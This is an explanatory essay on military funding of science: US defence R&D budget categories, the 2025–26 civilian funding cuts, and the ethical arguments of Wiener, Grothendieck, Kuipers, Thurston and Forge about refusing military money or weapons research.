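# Military funding of research: what scientists owe, and whether they should advocate peaceful uses of their work

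## How military money reaches researchers

Military funding of research is research money from a defence ministry, an armed service or one of their agencies, whatever the subject. It pays for work on missile engines, pure mathematics, battlefield surgery and social science. Much of it goes to universities, where recipients publish in ordinary journals and may never meet a soldier. Scientists have long disagreed about whether to accept it. Some refuse on principle, while others accept it because they see the work as contributing to their country's defence or because their field has little other funding. Those who accept it also disagree about whether they should concern themselves with how their results are later used, and whether they should argue publicly for peaceful uses.

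Military funding of university science in the United States took shape after the Second World War, when the armed services kept paying scientists they had first engaged during the war. The Navy opened the Office of Naval Research in 1946, four years before Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science outside medicine. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) dates from 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

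### Who pays, and how a grant works

Each US armed service has its own research budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a further "defense-wide" account, which funds agencies that serve all the branches, including the Missile Defense Agency and DARPA. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, most of whom stay only a few years, choose hard technical problems and pay universities and companies to work on them.

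Other countries have similar bodies. France has a Defence Innovation Agency, and Japan's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency has offered research grants to universities since 2015. None of these countries has a defence budget as large as the American one. Michael O'Hanlon, chairing the 2026 Brookings panel *The FY 2027 Defense Budget*, put the whole US defence budget for fiscal 2026 (which began in October 2025) at about $1 trillion, compared with some $600 billion for the rest of NATO combined and about $110 billion for France and Spain together. Research is only part of each of these budgets.

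The US administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War. An executive order of 5 September 2025 introduced this as a "secondary" name, and the government's statistical tables still use the old one. Both names, like "the Pentagon", refer to the same department.

A typical grant begins when the agency publishes a call for proposals, often titled a "broad agency announcement", which lists topics and the rules for applying. A researcher usually sends in a short outline first, called a white paper, and a programme manager may or may not encourage a full proposal. The researcher then submits the full proposal. Reviewers judge its scientific quality, and the agency also considers its relevance to military needs. If the proposal is successful, the university signs the award and keeps a share for overheads, while the researcher hires doctoral students, buys equipment and sends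 in progress reports. The resulting paper looks like any other, except for a line that thanks the agency and gives a grant number.

Topics for military-funded research can be very open. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Pentagon award for individual professors, invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research". Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) point out in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of US defence grant calls, that the call also requires a link to long-term national security needs and lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims.

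Universities often insist on the freedom to publish. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, making it one of the heaviest users of military money. By default, its policy bars restrictions on publishing that research, but it allows restricted work in "semi-autonomous" units outside the academic departments and makes exceptions within the departments too. Outsiders therefore can't read all of a university's military research in journals.

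### The budget categories 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget by type of work, using codes from 6.1 to 6.8. University researchers mostly receive money under the lowest-numbered codes.

Scientists do basic research (6.1) to understand something, with no specific application or product in mind, though the Pentagon expects the results to be useful one day. MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*, a guide from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists in its definition military capabilities that basic research may improve, from communications and surveillance to guidance and navigation. Applied research (6.2) is meant to meet a recognised military need. A study of how cracks spread through metal would be 6.1, and a search for the alloy that lasts longest in a helicopter rotor would be 6.2. In advanced technology development (6.3), teams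 build components and try them out in prototypes, in the field or in simulation.

The Pentagon calls these categories together its science and technology budget. Most of the remaining money goes to later stages: full prototypes, finished systems, and upgrades to equipment already in service. The amounts below come from *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, a table published by the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The last column shows the administration's proposal, which Congress need not follow.

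| US fiscal year, $ billion | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (preliminary) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 11.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| All codes, 6.1 to 6.8 | 148.1 | 141.4 | 141.2 |

In 2022 the Pentagon accounted for 41.2% of federal spending on research and development, according to Congressional Research Service (CRS) figures that Widder and colleagues cite, and less than a tenth of that money went to basic and applied research. The CRS puts the Pentagon's share at 50% for fiscal 2024. These percentages depend a good deal on what counts as development. Official research totals leave out upgrades to existing equipment (budget category 6.7) and software pilots (6.8), which lowers the Pentagon's 2025 figure from $141.4 billion to $89.2 billion. That is a little under half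 of the $192.2 billion estimated for all federal research and development that year in the CRS report *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*.

Basic and applied research made up about 6% of the Pentagon's research and development money in 2025. University science is therefore a small item in the Pentagon's budget, but military funding can be the main source of income for a robotics or computer science department. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting military basic research by 16%, so the Pentagon was not preparing to take over as the main funder of pure science.

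### What happened to the civilian alternative

Refusing military money is easier for researchers who can get other funding, but civilian funding in the United States became much less dependable in 2025 and 2026.

The largest upheaval was at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Following executive orders from the president, the health department began canceling existing grants in early 2025. It also stopped publishing notices of grant review meetings, a required step before new awards, and new awards fell. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in *Application of Impoundment Control Act to Availability of Funds for Grants* (2025) that the department had broken a 1974 law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated. By then NIH had ended more than 1,800 grants, according to the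 Washington Examiner's *Trump violated law by canceling NIH grants, government watchdog says* (2025), and between February and June it had committed roughly $8 billion less than in the same months of 2024.

The number kept rising, and in *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Ginexi (2026) counted at least 5,468 grants that NIH had terminated or suspended by April 2026. Courts had ordered some restored, but more than $450 million was still missing. Ginexi is a severe critic of the administration's policy, and the count mixes permanent losses with temporary ones. Even so, a scientist who turns down a Pentagon grant in favour of an NIH grant can no longer assume that the NIH funding will last the full term.

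The administration asked for about $3.9 billion for the NSF for fiscal 2026. An earlier Congress had authorised $17.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. But authorisations only set ceilings, and Congress had mostly appropriated less since 2023, so the gap between the two figures overstates the proposed cut. Congress did not have to follow the request, but applicants could see from it that the administration wanted to reduce the agency's funding.

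According to Ginexi, the NIH cancellations fell hardest on infectious disease, vaccines and health disparities. Few people had thought of the military as the natural funder of these fields. In September 2026, a dispute arose over military funding of infectious disease research.

On 3 September Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, which allots federal money, accused the Pentagon of a "secretive attempt to siphon research funds away from NIH". Her statement, in the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026), referred to billions of dollars and linked the plan to the cost of the war with Iran. Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, replied the next day in the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026) that "not one dollar has been transferred".

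NIH's *Interagency Agreement* (2026) with the Pentagon allows NIH to send funds to a Pentagon office for chemical and biological defence, but it commits no money itself, and each transfer needs a separate order. The office then awards contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIH makes the final decisions on products for civilians, and the Pentagon office makes them on products for troops. The agreement runs until 30 September 2036, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

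The amount that might flow through the channel is less clear. The money would come from NIH's infectious-disease institute, which has $6.6 billion for 2026. Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget* (2026) cites reporting by the journal *Nature* that the Pentagon wanted up to a third of that and was told it should settle for about 10%, or some $660 million. The DC Sociological Society's *inside the US military's plan to tap huge sums from the NIH* (2026) reproduces a passage from *Nature* in which NIH employees said the agency was choosing projects to move and hoped to finish by the end of September. Cole's denial came almost four weeks before that deadline, so it does not show what happened afterwards.

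A virologist might keep working on the same antiviral drug, for the same patients, and find that her contract now came from the Pentagon.

### Dual use, weapons research and three separate questions

Knowledge or technology is *dual use* if it has both civilian and military uses. Examples include the antiviral drug, satellite positioning, encryption and most of computer science. The European Union's export rules use the term in much the same sense. Biologists sometimes use it more narrowly, for research on pathogens that somebody could use to cause deliberate harm.

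*Weapons research* is research meant to design or improve weapons or the systems they depend on. The Pentagon funds a great deal of research that has nothing to do with weapons, while the Department of Energy, a civilian agency, spent about $3.8 billion on research and development for nuclear weapons in fiscal 2025, according to preliminary figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. People can also disagree about what counts as weapons research. In a debate about the ethics of military funding, Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science classified an autonomous tactical vehicle named "Crusher" as non-weapons research because, as Widder and colleagues report, the university had not itself mounted any weapons on it. Someone who includes the systems that weapons depend on might well classify it as weapons research.

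Arguments about military funding often conflate whether researchers may take the money, whether they may do the work, and whether they must speak about its use. A researcher can answer these three questions separately.

The Office of Naval Research might offer a 6.1 (basic research) grant, with full freedom to publish, to develop an algorithm that lets a small drone work out its position from camera images when satellite signals fail. A mountain rescue team could use the algorithm, and so could a maker of guided missiles.

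One researcher has no objection to the algorithm but declines the grant because she does not want her laboratory to depend on the Navy. She writes the same code on an NSF grant instead. A colleague at another university accepts the Navy's money without qualms. Two years later, the Navy offers him a 6.2 project to fit the algorithm to a particular missile, and he turns it down. He objects to the work itself and would also refuse it from a private company.

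Neither researcher has decided whether to speak publicly. *Advocating peaceful uses* means publicly arguing for limits on a technology's military uses, or for its civilian uses instead. The researcher who refused the Navy has published her code, so missile makers and rescue teams can both download it. She may feel that this obliges her to speak, or she may feel no more responsible for a missile than someone who wrote a geometry textbook would. Her colleague might think the Navy is entitled to use the published method as it likes. Or he might keep the grant and campaign in his free time for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets.

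## The case for refusing military money

The researcher in the drone example who turned down the Navy wanted to keep her laboratory independent. Real scientists have given several other reasons for refusing military money. Some of these reasons would rule out any payment from a defence ministry, while others rule out only work on certain weapons or money from a government that behaves badly.

### Wiener's missile paper

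Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked during the Second World War on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for a wartime government research committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) acknowledged the custom that scholars share information with anyone who seriously asks for it. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that sharing it was not always innocent, and his correspondent had told him the project involved guided missiles. Wiener believed these weapons could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to consider who received his ideas.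 On this view, people who share information are responsible for the results they can foresee.

Wiener also cared about who decides what scientists can share. During the war the military had kept scientists on related projects, and even on the same project, from talking freely to each other. He expected that continuing this practice in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that he was censoring himself, but wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

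Wiener refused to hand over a paper, not to accept a grant, so his reasoning applies only partly to military money. A scientist who signs a contract to report her results to a missile office gives information to people whose purpose she knows, which Wiener refused to do. If she takes an open 6.1 (basic research) grant in number theory and publishes everything, the Navy may learn little more than any other reader. Civilian funding does not prevent military use, since missile makers can use the drone code that the NSF paid for.

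Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a two-part article in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but criticised it on several grounds, including consistency. Fenwick argued that nobody can tell which data will turn out to be militarily useful, so a scientist who suppresses some information seems committed to suppressing all of it. Wiener could answer that he was not guessing about distant applications, because a missile engineer had asked him for a paper to use on missiles. But Wiener also said he did not expect to publish future work that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Fenwick's objection holds against this statement, because almost any mathematics *may* do such damage. In 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in machines, which missile engineers could also read.

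Fenwick also asked how someone could condemn missiles that kill civilians but condone bombing whole cities from aircraft. Wiener had not defended such bombing in his letter, and he could reply that the government's conduct in the war had changed his mind about helping it. Fenwick then argued that Wiener was wrong to blame the generals, because scientists, including Albert Einstein, had alerted the American military to the possibility of an atomic bomb. But if scientists can start a weapons programme, they have all the more reason to think about what they give the military.

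The remaining criticism was that the refusal would achieve little. Wiener agreed, since the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and he called his protest *pro forma*. The objection that someone else will do the work applies to every refusal. Wiener's only answer was to make his refusal public, hoping that other scientists would read the letter and make their own decisions. Fenwick doubted that individuals could do much at all, because research had become a collective enterprise that only big business and the state could pay for. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received more than $200 million in research contracts during the war.

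His argument also depends on a factual claim about missiles. In 1947 the best-known example was the German V-2, which could hit a city but not much else. Guided missiles have since shot down bombers and other missiles, so a scientist could accept all of Wiener's moral reasoning and still send the paper to an air-defence team. The argument rules out work with a foreseeable bad use, whoever pays for it, but permits much military funding. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) takes a similar position. It raises concerns about projects that lead directly and quickly to deadlier weapons, but does not ask universities to give up all military funding. Nor does it treat defence-funded research with only diffuse military benefits as a major threat to academic freedom. It recommends that universities supervise military money as carefully as many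 of them supervise money from industry.

### Grothendieck and passive collaboration

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry, refused far more than Wiener did. In 1970 he resigned from the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a small research institute near Paris. The usual account, given in The Independent's *Alexander Grothendieck* (2014), is that he left when he learned that the institute received money from the French defence ministry.

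The military funding was small. Gualtieri (2026), in *Survivre et Vivre*, puts it at about 5% of the institute's operating funds, and Jewish Currents' *The Shock Tactics of Alexander Grothendieck* at no more than 5% of its budget. The usual account also omits a quarrel over the money. The director had given written assurances about it, and the chairman of the board had made a promise in conversation with Grothendieck and a colleague, but in May 1970 the board voted to accept the ministry's money for that year. On 25 May Grothendieck told the institute's scientific committee that he would leave and break off scientific relations with the institute, as with any other that took military subsidies. He said he would gladly resume them if the institute gave up the money.

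That offer suggests that the money was more than a pretext. So does his own account from 1984, quoted in the biography chapter *Directeur de Recherche, 1984-1988*, which attributes his departure to serious disagreements with the management and his colleagues over ethical and scientific principles. But his interests were changing too. He had spent a few weeks in wartime Vietnam in 1967 and had been in France for the revolt of May 1968, and both probably influenced him, according to Jewish Currents. By the summer of 1970 he was giving public lectures on nuclear weapons and starting a political group, Survivre ("to survive"). The ministry's money was a real cause of the break, and the broken promises made it worse, but he might well have left before long without either.

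*The Responsibility of the Scientist Today* (Master, 2021) quotes at length from an essay in which Grothendieck set out his general position. He argued that only a few scientists work directly for the military but virtually all collaborate "passively", by accepting army contracts, organising seminars with army money, or drawing a salary from an institution that regularly receives it. He thought this was wrong because scientists had done more than anyone to create the dangers of modern technology and understood them better than most people. They also had secure, comfortable and prestigious jobs, so they could not claim to be helpless. In his view, they should at least refuse to collaborate with the military and warn the public.

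This is a charge of *complicity*, which means moral responsibility for a wrong that others commit, because one contributed to it. It is not obvious what a pure mathematician contributes. The French army paid a twentieth of the bills at a centre for algebraic geometry and got no weapon from it. Grothendieck answered that scientists, by taking the money without thinking about it, had together let the military gain powerful influence over pure research.

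The military did have a hold on some fields. *Military Funding in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1987) reports a survey of the four leading US computer science departments in 1985, in which the Pentagon supplied an average of $279,000 per faculty member and the NSF $31,000. Thurston, an American mathematician, wrote that the military in effect owned such departments. The same could not be said of an institute that got 5% of its money from the ministry, so Grothendieck's complaint there has to rest on principle or on the possibility that the 5% would grow.

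Passive collaboration can include very indirect ties to the military. In 1971 a sizable group of scientists objected to NATO's funding of a summer school on mathematical logic in Cambridge and, according to the biography's chapter *The Provocateur*, organised a counter-conference. In the discussion that Master started, the mathematician John Baez described becoming a subcontractor on a DARPA programme about complex systems. He left mainly because it gave him no time for ideas that interested him, but also because the military applications had become clearer and he did not want to pursue them. He later worked on biochemistry with a colleague who had Defense Department money, and judged that the benefits outweighed any harm. Master understood Grothendieck to be arguing against this kind of collaboration too.

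In an exchange on the website AskPhilosophers, which Solomon (2009) began by answering a scientist's question about DARPA grants, the philosopher Thomas Pogge said that research is not always justified when its benefits outweigh its harm. He gave the example of the Tuskegee experiments, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated in order to study the disease. But those doctors wronged their own subjects, whereas Baez's biochemistry wronged nobody directly. Pogge's point supports Grothendieck only if taking part in a military-funded project is wrong in itself, which is what the two sides disagree about.

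At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice in September 1970, the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin lectured on the mathematics of pursuit, with one aircraft chasing another as an application. *After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, from the same biography, describes how Grothendieck, who had not heard the talk, then took the podium and asked whether mathematicians should give up research with military applications. Pontryagin eventually replied that all mathematics could serve military purposes, so mathematicians could not concern themselves with such applications.

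This is Fenwick's objection to Wiener again. Wiener could answer it by pointing to a request for a particular weapon, but Grothendieck could not. In a lecture that June, he had partly accepted the objection, describing mathematical research itself as dangerous because it was part of technological progress. That position is consistent, but it makes the source of the money much less important. If mathematical research is dangerous whoever funds it, the natural conclusion is to stop doing it rather than to refuse military grants. Few of his colleagues followed him in doing either. At the congress, which almost three thousand people attended, Survivre gained four members and 1,300 francs in donations.

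### Kuipers and refusal as testimony

Benjamin Kuipers, an American AI researcher, does not claim that every military grant does harm. He refuses them all anyway.

During the Vietnam War, Kuipers applied for recognition as a conscientious objector and decided to go to jail if the draft board turned him down. The board granted his request. *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile of him in his old college's magazine, recounts what followed. Kuipers became a Quaker in 1975. As a doctoral student at MIT, he worked on a "cognitive map", a representation of the space around a robot that a computer builds from the robot's sensor data. DARPA then paid for a postdoctoral year. When he looked for further support, he realised that the only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to take military money again.

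He explains the decision in his essay *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* He does not want his life's work to contribute to war. On its own, this would justify turning down the missile sponsors but accepting, say, an Army grant for malaria research. He has two further reasons for refusing all military funding.

One argument concerns the people who depend on a grant. The computer scientist William Rapaport, who took part in the same exchange as Solomon, recalled Kuipers telling him that the military could withdraw its money if Kuipers refused a request that went against his beliefs. Kuipers would then have to dismiss the students and postdocs whom the grant paid. A professor in that position might find it very hard to say no. It is easier to refuse the money at the start, when nobody's job is at risk. This practical argument gets stronger as the grant gets larger. Civilian agencies can also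 cancel grants, as the NIH did on a large scale in 2025, but they are much less likely to ask researchers to work on weapons.

Another reason to refuse military money is to make one's beliefs clear to others. Kuipers calls his refusal a testimony, a word Quakers use for a belief that they make public through the way they live. Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, quotes him as saying that a testimony "has to be clear and visible to be useful". He concedes in the same passage that military agencies pay for some virtuous research. But accepting even a benign grant would not send a clear message. Anyone can understand a complete refusal, but a colleague who sees the Navy's name in a paper's acknowledgements cannot tell that its author has turned down three other Navy projects.

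The rule therefore goes by the funder's name, which is a poor guide to harm. The scientist whose question Solomon answered made this objection, noting that DARPA had paid for work that helped amputees, while the military had probably used some NSF-funded work. Solomon agreed that the name was fallible but called it a rough guide, and added that people *perceive* the funder as affecting the research. That perception matters a great deal for Kuipers's purpose, because he is trying to send people a message.

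A testimony is worth the sacrifice only if people notice it. A well-known professor who lectures about his refusal reaches many more people than a doctoral student who quietly declines a stipend. A testimony also places no clear duty on anyone else. Rapaport had another Quaker colleague who thought it acceptable to take the money, because her work was not aimed at killing people and she would rather the military gave it to her than to someone with other ideas. Joanna Bryson, also an AI researcher, made the opposite choice to Kuipers too, as she explains in *Why I took military funding* (Bryson, 2016).

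Some researchers want a whole field to refuse together. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) urges people who study artificial intelligence in games to help one another move away from defence funding, even where the research is not explicitly military. It also calls for authors to disclose indirect military links. One of its reasons is that some members of the field had fled the actions of the same militaries whose money their colleagues welcomed. A malaria grant from such a military could offend these members as much as a missile grant, so on this point the source of the money matters in itself, whatever the research might produce.

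### The budget argument

Researchers who take military money for harmless work sometimes say that they do good both through the work itself and by leaving the Pentagon less to spend on weapons. Science for Peace's *The Problem Of Military Funding Of Non Military Research* (1988), from a peace education group in Toronto, argues that taking the money has the opposite effect.

Suppose that an army pays for a vaccine. The vaccine then counts among the benefits of the army's budget, and elected officials find it harder to see how much of that budget buys defence and how much buys public health. By accepting the grant, a scientist "provides additional justification for future budget requests". The military ends up in control of a larger share of the country's research. If people want the vaccine, the group argues, the government should transfer the money to a public health agency, which can fund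 the same work. (The NIH's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allows for transfers in the opposite direction.)

Science for Peace therefore urges scientists to refuse military money for research that has nothing to do with weapons. A missile grant does not obscure what the military budget is for in the same way, because its purpose is obvious. Someone who accepted both this argument and Wiener's would refuse almost all military money.

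Thurston strengthened the argument by pointing out that the whole federal budget for mathematics research was about one five-thousandth of the military budget, roughly the price of a single fighter plane. Mathematicians who took military money were therefore not keeping a noticeable sum away from weapons, and they gave the military prestige in return. He quoted an official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, whose office funded university research. The official said the office was "trying to sell something to Congress", and that being able to name a researcher at MIT gave it "really something to sell". Thurston compared such grants to an advertising budget and told mathematicians to consider whether they wanted to promote the product.

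The quotation is good evidence that at least one official used academic research in this way, but it does not show that Congress voted for more money as a result. Benign research can also make a military budget look wasteful. The Republican senator Tom Coburn's report *Department of Everything* listed $6 billion of Pentagon research with little or no connection to defence or military medicine as a possible saving. Coburn wanted to reduce the deficit, whereas Science for Peace wanted the money transferred to civilian agencies. In its 2026 proposal, the administration cut military basic research but left the Pentagon's research and development total almost unchanged, so it evidently did not think it needed the basic research to justify the rest. The effect may have been stronger in the 1980s, when the administration was defending a new programme that many scientists thought could not work.

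The argument also assumes that the military budget is too large. A scientist who thinks the armed forces are short of money could accept every step and conclude she should take the grant.

Thurston had other reasons that do not depend on the size of the budget. He thought the military was buying access to researchers and their ways of thinking, which were worth more to it than their theorems. He also thought grants made people less willing to criticise. The director of DARPA's mathematics programme had told grant-holders that they needed to go out and support it, and a senior Pentagon official had said he would like to cut off funded scientists who "bite the hand that feeds them". Master has since made a similar appeal, which Leinster (2020) passed on to other mathematicians in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*: "it's time to stop letting the military benefit from our work".

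Thurston rejected the argument that scientists should respect voters' choice of a strong military, because scientists were already helping to make that choice. The American mathematical societies were lobbying Congress and the Pentagon for more military money for mathematics, so they could hardly claim to be obeying a decision they had helped bring about. Yet he did not condemn the individuals who took the grants. Some worked in fields where they had little alternative, and he left the decision to each person's conscience. His main demand was that the country fund basic research through civilian agencies.

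### Refusals that depend on the government

Grothendieck objected to military money whichever country paid it. He resigned over French money, challenged a Soviet mathematician, and wrote that both communist and capitalist states pampered their scientists. Others refuse because they object to what a particular government is doing.

*Why I do not accept funding from the armed forces*, a statement on the website of Colorado State University's statistics department, begins "I'm not a pacifist or an idealist." Its author accepts that the United States may need a military, but objects to torture, imprisonment without trial, drone strikes that killed children, and rape in the military that mostly went unchecked. The author asks other scientists to refuse military money for as long as the government commits and sanctions such crimes. This refusal is more like a strike than an expression of personal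 conviction, because the government could end it by changing its conduct. It needs many participants to have any effect, and they would have to agree on when the government had done enough.

A particular war can also prompt a more general objection. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, criticises North Carolina State University's pursuit of military funding and refers to the children who died in Minab during the war with Iran. But it says that military violence of this kind *inevitably* destroys innocent lives. If that is true, the objection applied before the war and will still apply after it ends.

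Neither Thurston nor Wiener thought that working with the military was always wrong. Thurston allowed that it may have been appropriate for the military to take responsibility for scientific research during the Second World War and shortly afterwards, but by 1987 he thought it was dangerous. Wiener willingly wrote his paper for the American government while it was fighting Germany and Japan. Less than two years after they surrendered, he refused to pass it on.

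## The argument that researchers should never design weapons

Norbert Wiener refused to help with one kind of weapon, but John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, concludes that nobody should design any. Forge thinks that no weapons designer can take back their work, just as Wiener could refuse to send his wartime paper to a missile engineer but could not recall the copies that already existed. Forge came to the subject through the atomic bomb. Some of the scientists who began that work feared a German bomb, and many were dismayed when the United States used theirs on Japan.

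### The argument step by step

Forge (2014), in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, summarises a longer case that he has made in several books and papers. Its steps are:

1. Harming people is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm as it causes.
2. Knowingly giving others the means to harm is wrong unless the same condition holds.
3. Weapons designers provide such means, because weapons exist to do harm.
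4. The usual justification is that a country needs weapons for defence or deterrence, but no weapon can serve only those purposes.
5. A design is lasting knowledge, and its maker cannot know who will use it or why.
6. A designer therefore never has good enough reason to think her work justified, and she should not do it.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge imagines a weapons researcher called J who objects that she harms nobody. She says she goes to the laboratory, does calculations and goes home, and not even an animal gets hurt. Forge agrees that J does no harm herself, but argues that she does wrong by giving other people the means to do harm, and that someone who works in a weapons laboratory can hardly claim not to know she is doing this.

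Forge thinks it is always wrong to design a weapon, but he does not hold the designer responsible for every death it causes. He discussed this in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), an exchange with Jai Galliott, an ethicist at the University of New South Wales who has also worked for armed forces. In Forge's view, a designer is responsible for particular killings if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in the conflict where they occurred. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and more than forty years later German death squads carried it when they murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for those murders.

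### Why Forge thinks no weapon is inherently defensive

Forge argues that there are defensive missions but no purely defensive weapons. If he is right, researchers can't justify designing a weapon on the grounds that it could only ever protect people. His example is the strongest candidate he can find for a purely defensive weapon, President Reagan's shield against nuclear missiles. Reagan seemed to want it to protect the United States from a Soviet first strike. The Soviet government feared that the Americans would strike first and then use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. The interceptors would be the same in either case. Aggressors also need protection when their victims shoot back, as in 1973, when Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles covered its attack on Israeli forces across the Suez Canal.

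Deterrence has a similar problem, since it depends on the relationship between particular states at a particular time. NATO's cruise missiles helped deter the Warsaw Pact, but after the Cold War the United States fitted such missiles with new warheads and fired them in the Gulf Wars. Precision doesn't solve the problem either, because a guided bomb that lets an air force destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it also lets an attacker hit the hospital.

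Henschke, in *Weapons for pacifism*, suggests that there may be a moral duty to design "pacifist" weapons, and considers four kinds, including a space defence system like Reagan's. Forge's point about first strikes is a serious problem for that example, but he has shown only that any weapon *can* help an aggressor, not how often it will. A concrete bunker on a border is much more useful to a defender than to an invader. A designer who accepts that nothing is purely defensive could still choose projects that favour defenders, if it is morally permissible to act on probabilities.

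### Designs that outlast their wars

Forge thinks the Soviet tank factories of the Second World War were justified in building T-34s to fight the Germans. The Soviet army later used other tanks of the same design to put down the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. A tank wears out, but anyone with the plans, skills and materials can build another. Factories in at least ten countries have made Mikhail Kalashnikov's rifle, the AK-47, and many others have copied it. In 2006 Kalashnikov told *The Times* that its use against peaceful people distressed him, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country.

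Forge (2009), in *Proportionality, just war theory and weapons innovation*, applied this to just war theory, which concerns when war is permissible. One of its conditions is that the harm a war does must not greatly exceed the benefits. Forge used the AK-47, the atomic bomb and the ancient Greek catapult to argue that new weapons always add harm, and that nobody can determine how much before the war. According to Forge's chapter *The Real Costs of War*, a weapons designer has to justify her work when she decides to do it, and a good outcome later does not change this.

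The T-34 is an awkward case for Forge. It is his best example of justified arms production, but the factories could not have built the tank unless somebody had designed it first, and he says nobody should have done that work. He must therefore condemn the design while approving of the production. He can do so consistently, since people sometimes put the results of a wrong act to good use.

Forge does not assume, as pacifists do, that fighting a war is always wrong, so he can say that the crews of the T-34s were right to fight. A pacifist could design a weapon as a bluff, hoping to deter an invader without ever intending to fire it, but Forge would forbid that. Even if every researcher in the world obeyed him, armies could still fight with Kalashnikovs, because the plans for those already exist.

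### How the view hardened

In 2004 Forge still allowed exceptions. He argued that engineers have a professional duty not to provide the means to harm, but that they could design a weapon if they had a strong assurance that people would use it only justly and in a just cause.

By 2007 Forge wanted to endorse complete refusal but did not quite do so. He advised young scientists never to do weapons research in peacetime, and to do it only under an immediate threat of aggression. He also advised them to form a collective, keep the patents, license the designs to the state until the danger had passed, and then have any remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian. Licensing would not stop unauthorised copying, and Forge himself noted that some AK-47s may have been made by people who took the rifle apart and copied it. Waiting for an immediate threat may also mean starting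 too late. The physicist Leo Szilard began pressing for research on an atomic bomb in 1935, and the first bombs were ready ten years later.

In *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019), Forge abandoned his earlier exceptions and concluded that weapons research is never permissible. In 2004 he had asked for a strong assurance about future use, but in 2019 he argued that no designer can ever have one. The change therefore rests mostly on a factual claim about how little designers can know, rather than on a new moral principle.

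The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus reviewed Forge's 2019 book and described it as a shorter, more accessible version of a case Forge had made in 2013, with some subtle revisions. He judged that Forge had shown weapons research to be "a formidable challenge for practical ethics", but added that how to deal with it "remains to be seen". Leveringhaus called Forge's work an inspiration in his *Foreword* (2021) to the journal issue that carried the debate with Galliott, though he did not say that Forge was right.

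### Does ignorance of the future settle the matter?

Forge switches between two standards. He says that providing new means to harm is justified if there is good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He then argues that no designer can have good reason to believe her weapon will have *only* justified uses. The second standard is far more demanding, because a weapon could have some terrible uses and still prevent more harm than it caused.

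Suppose a designer thinks that a new air-defence missile has an 80% chance of saving 10,000 civilians in the current war, which is an expected 8,000 lives. Someone who reasons by expected value would then ask whether later, unjust uses are likely to kill more people than that. Unjust uses of a cheap rifle that lasts for decades and that any workshop can copy might easily kill more. The answer could be different for a missile that needs a rare radar and will be obsolete in fifteen years.

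Forge would reply that she has no basis for such numbers, and that if she does not know, she must not design the weapon, because designing weapons is wrong unless she can justify it. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the person who makes the weapon. But her uncertainty varies from one weapon to another, and Forge's main examples are among the longest-lived designs in history. Hobbyists still build the one-armed catapult from its original plans. Forge also points out that old designs can contribute to new ones, as today's thermonuclear weapons still use the implosion method that physicists worked out for the 1945 bombs. Yet unforeseen uses can also be good. Forge himself accepts, for the sake of argument, that the North Vietnamese army was justified in using the AK-47 to defend its homeland, which Kalashnikov could not have foreseen in the 1940s. Uncertainty is a strong reason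 against designing cheap, durable weapons that are easy to copy, but it does not show that designing a weapon can never be justified.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Galliott objected that the same reasoning would forbid most technology. Cars kill people, and their designers cannot foresee every use, but governments regulate cars and drivers instead of banning new designs. The philosopher David Resnik had already raised this objection in a review of Forge's 2013 book.

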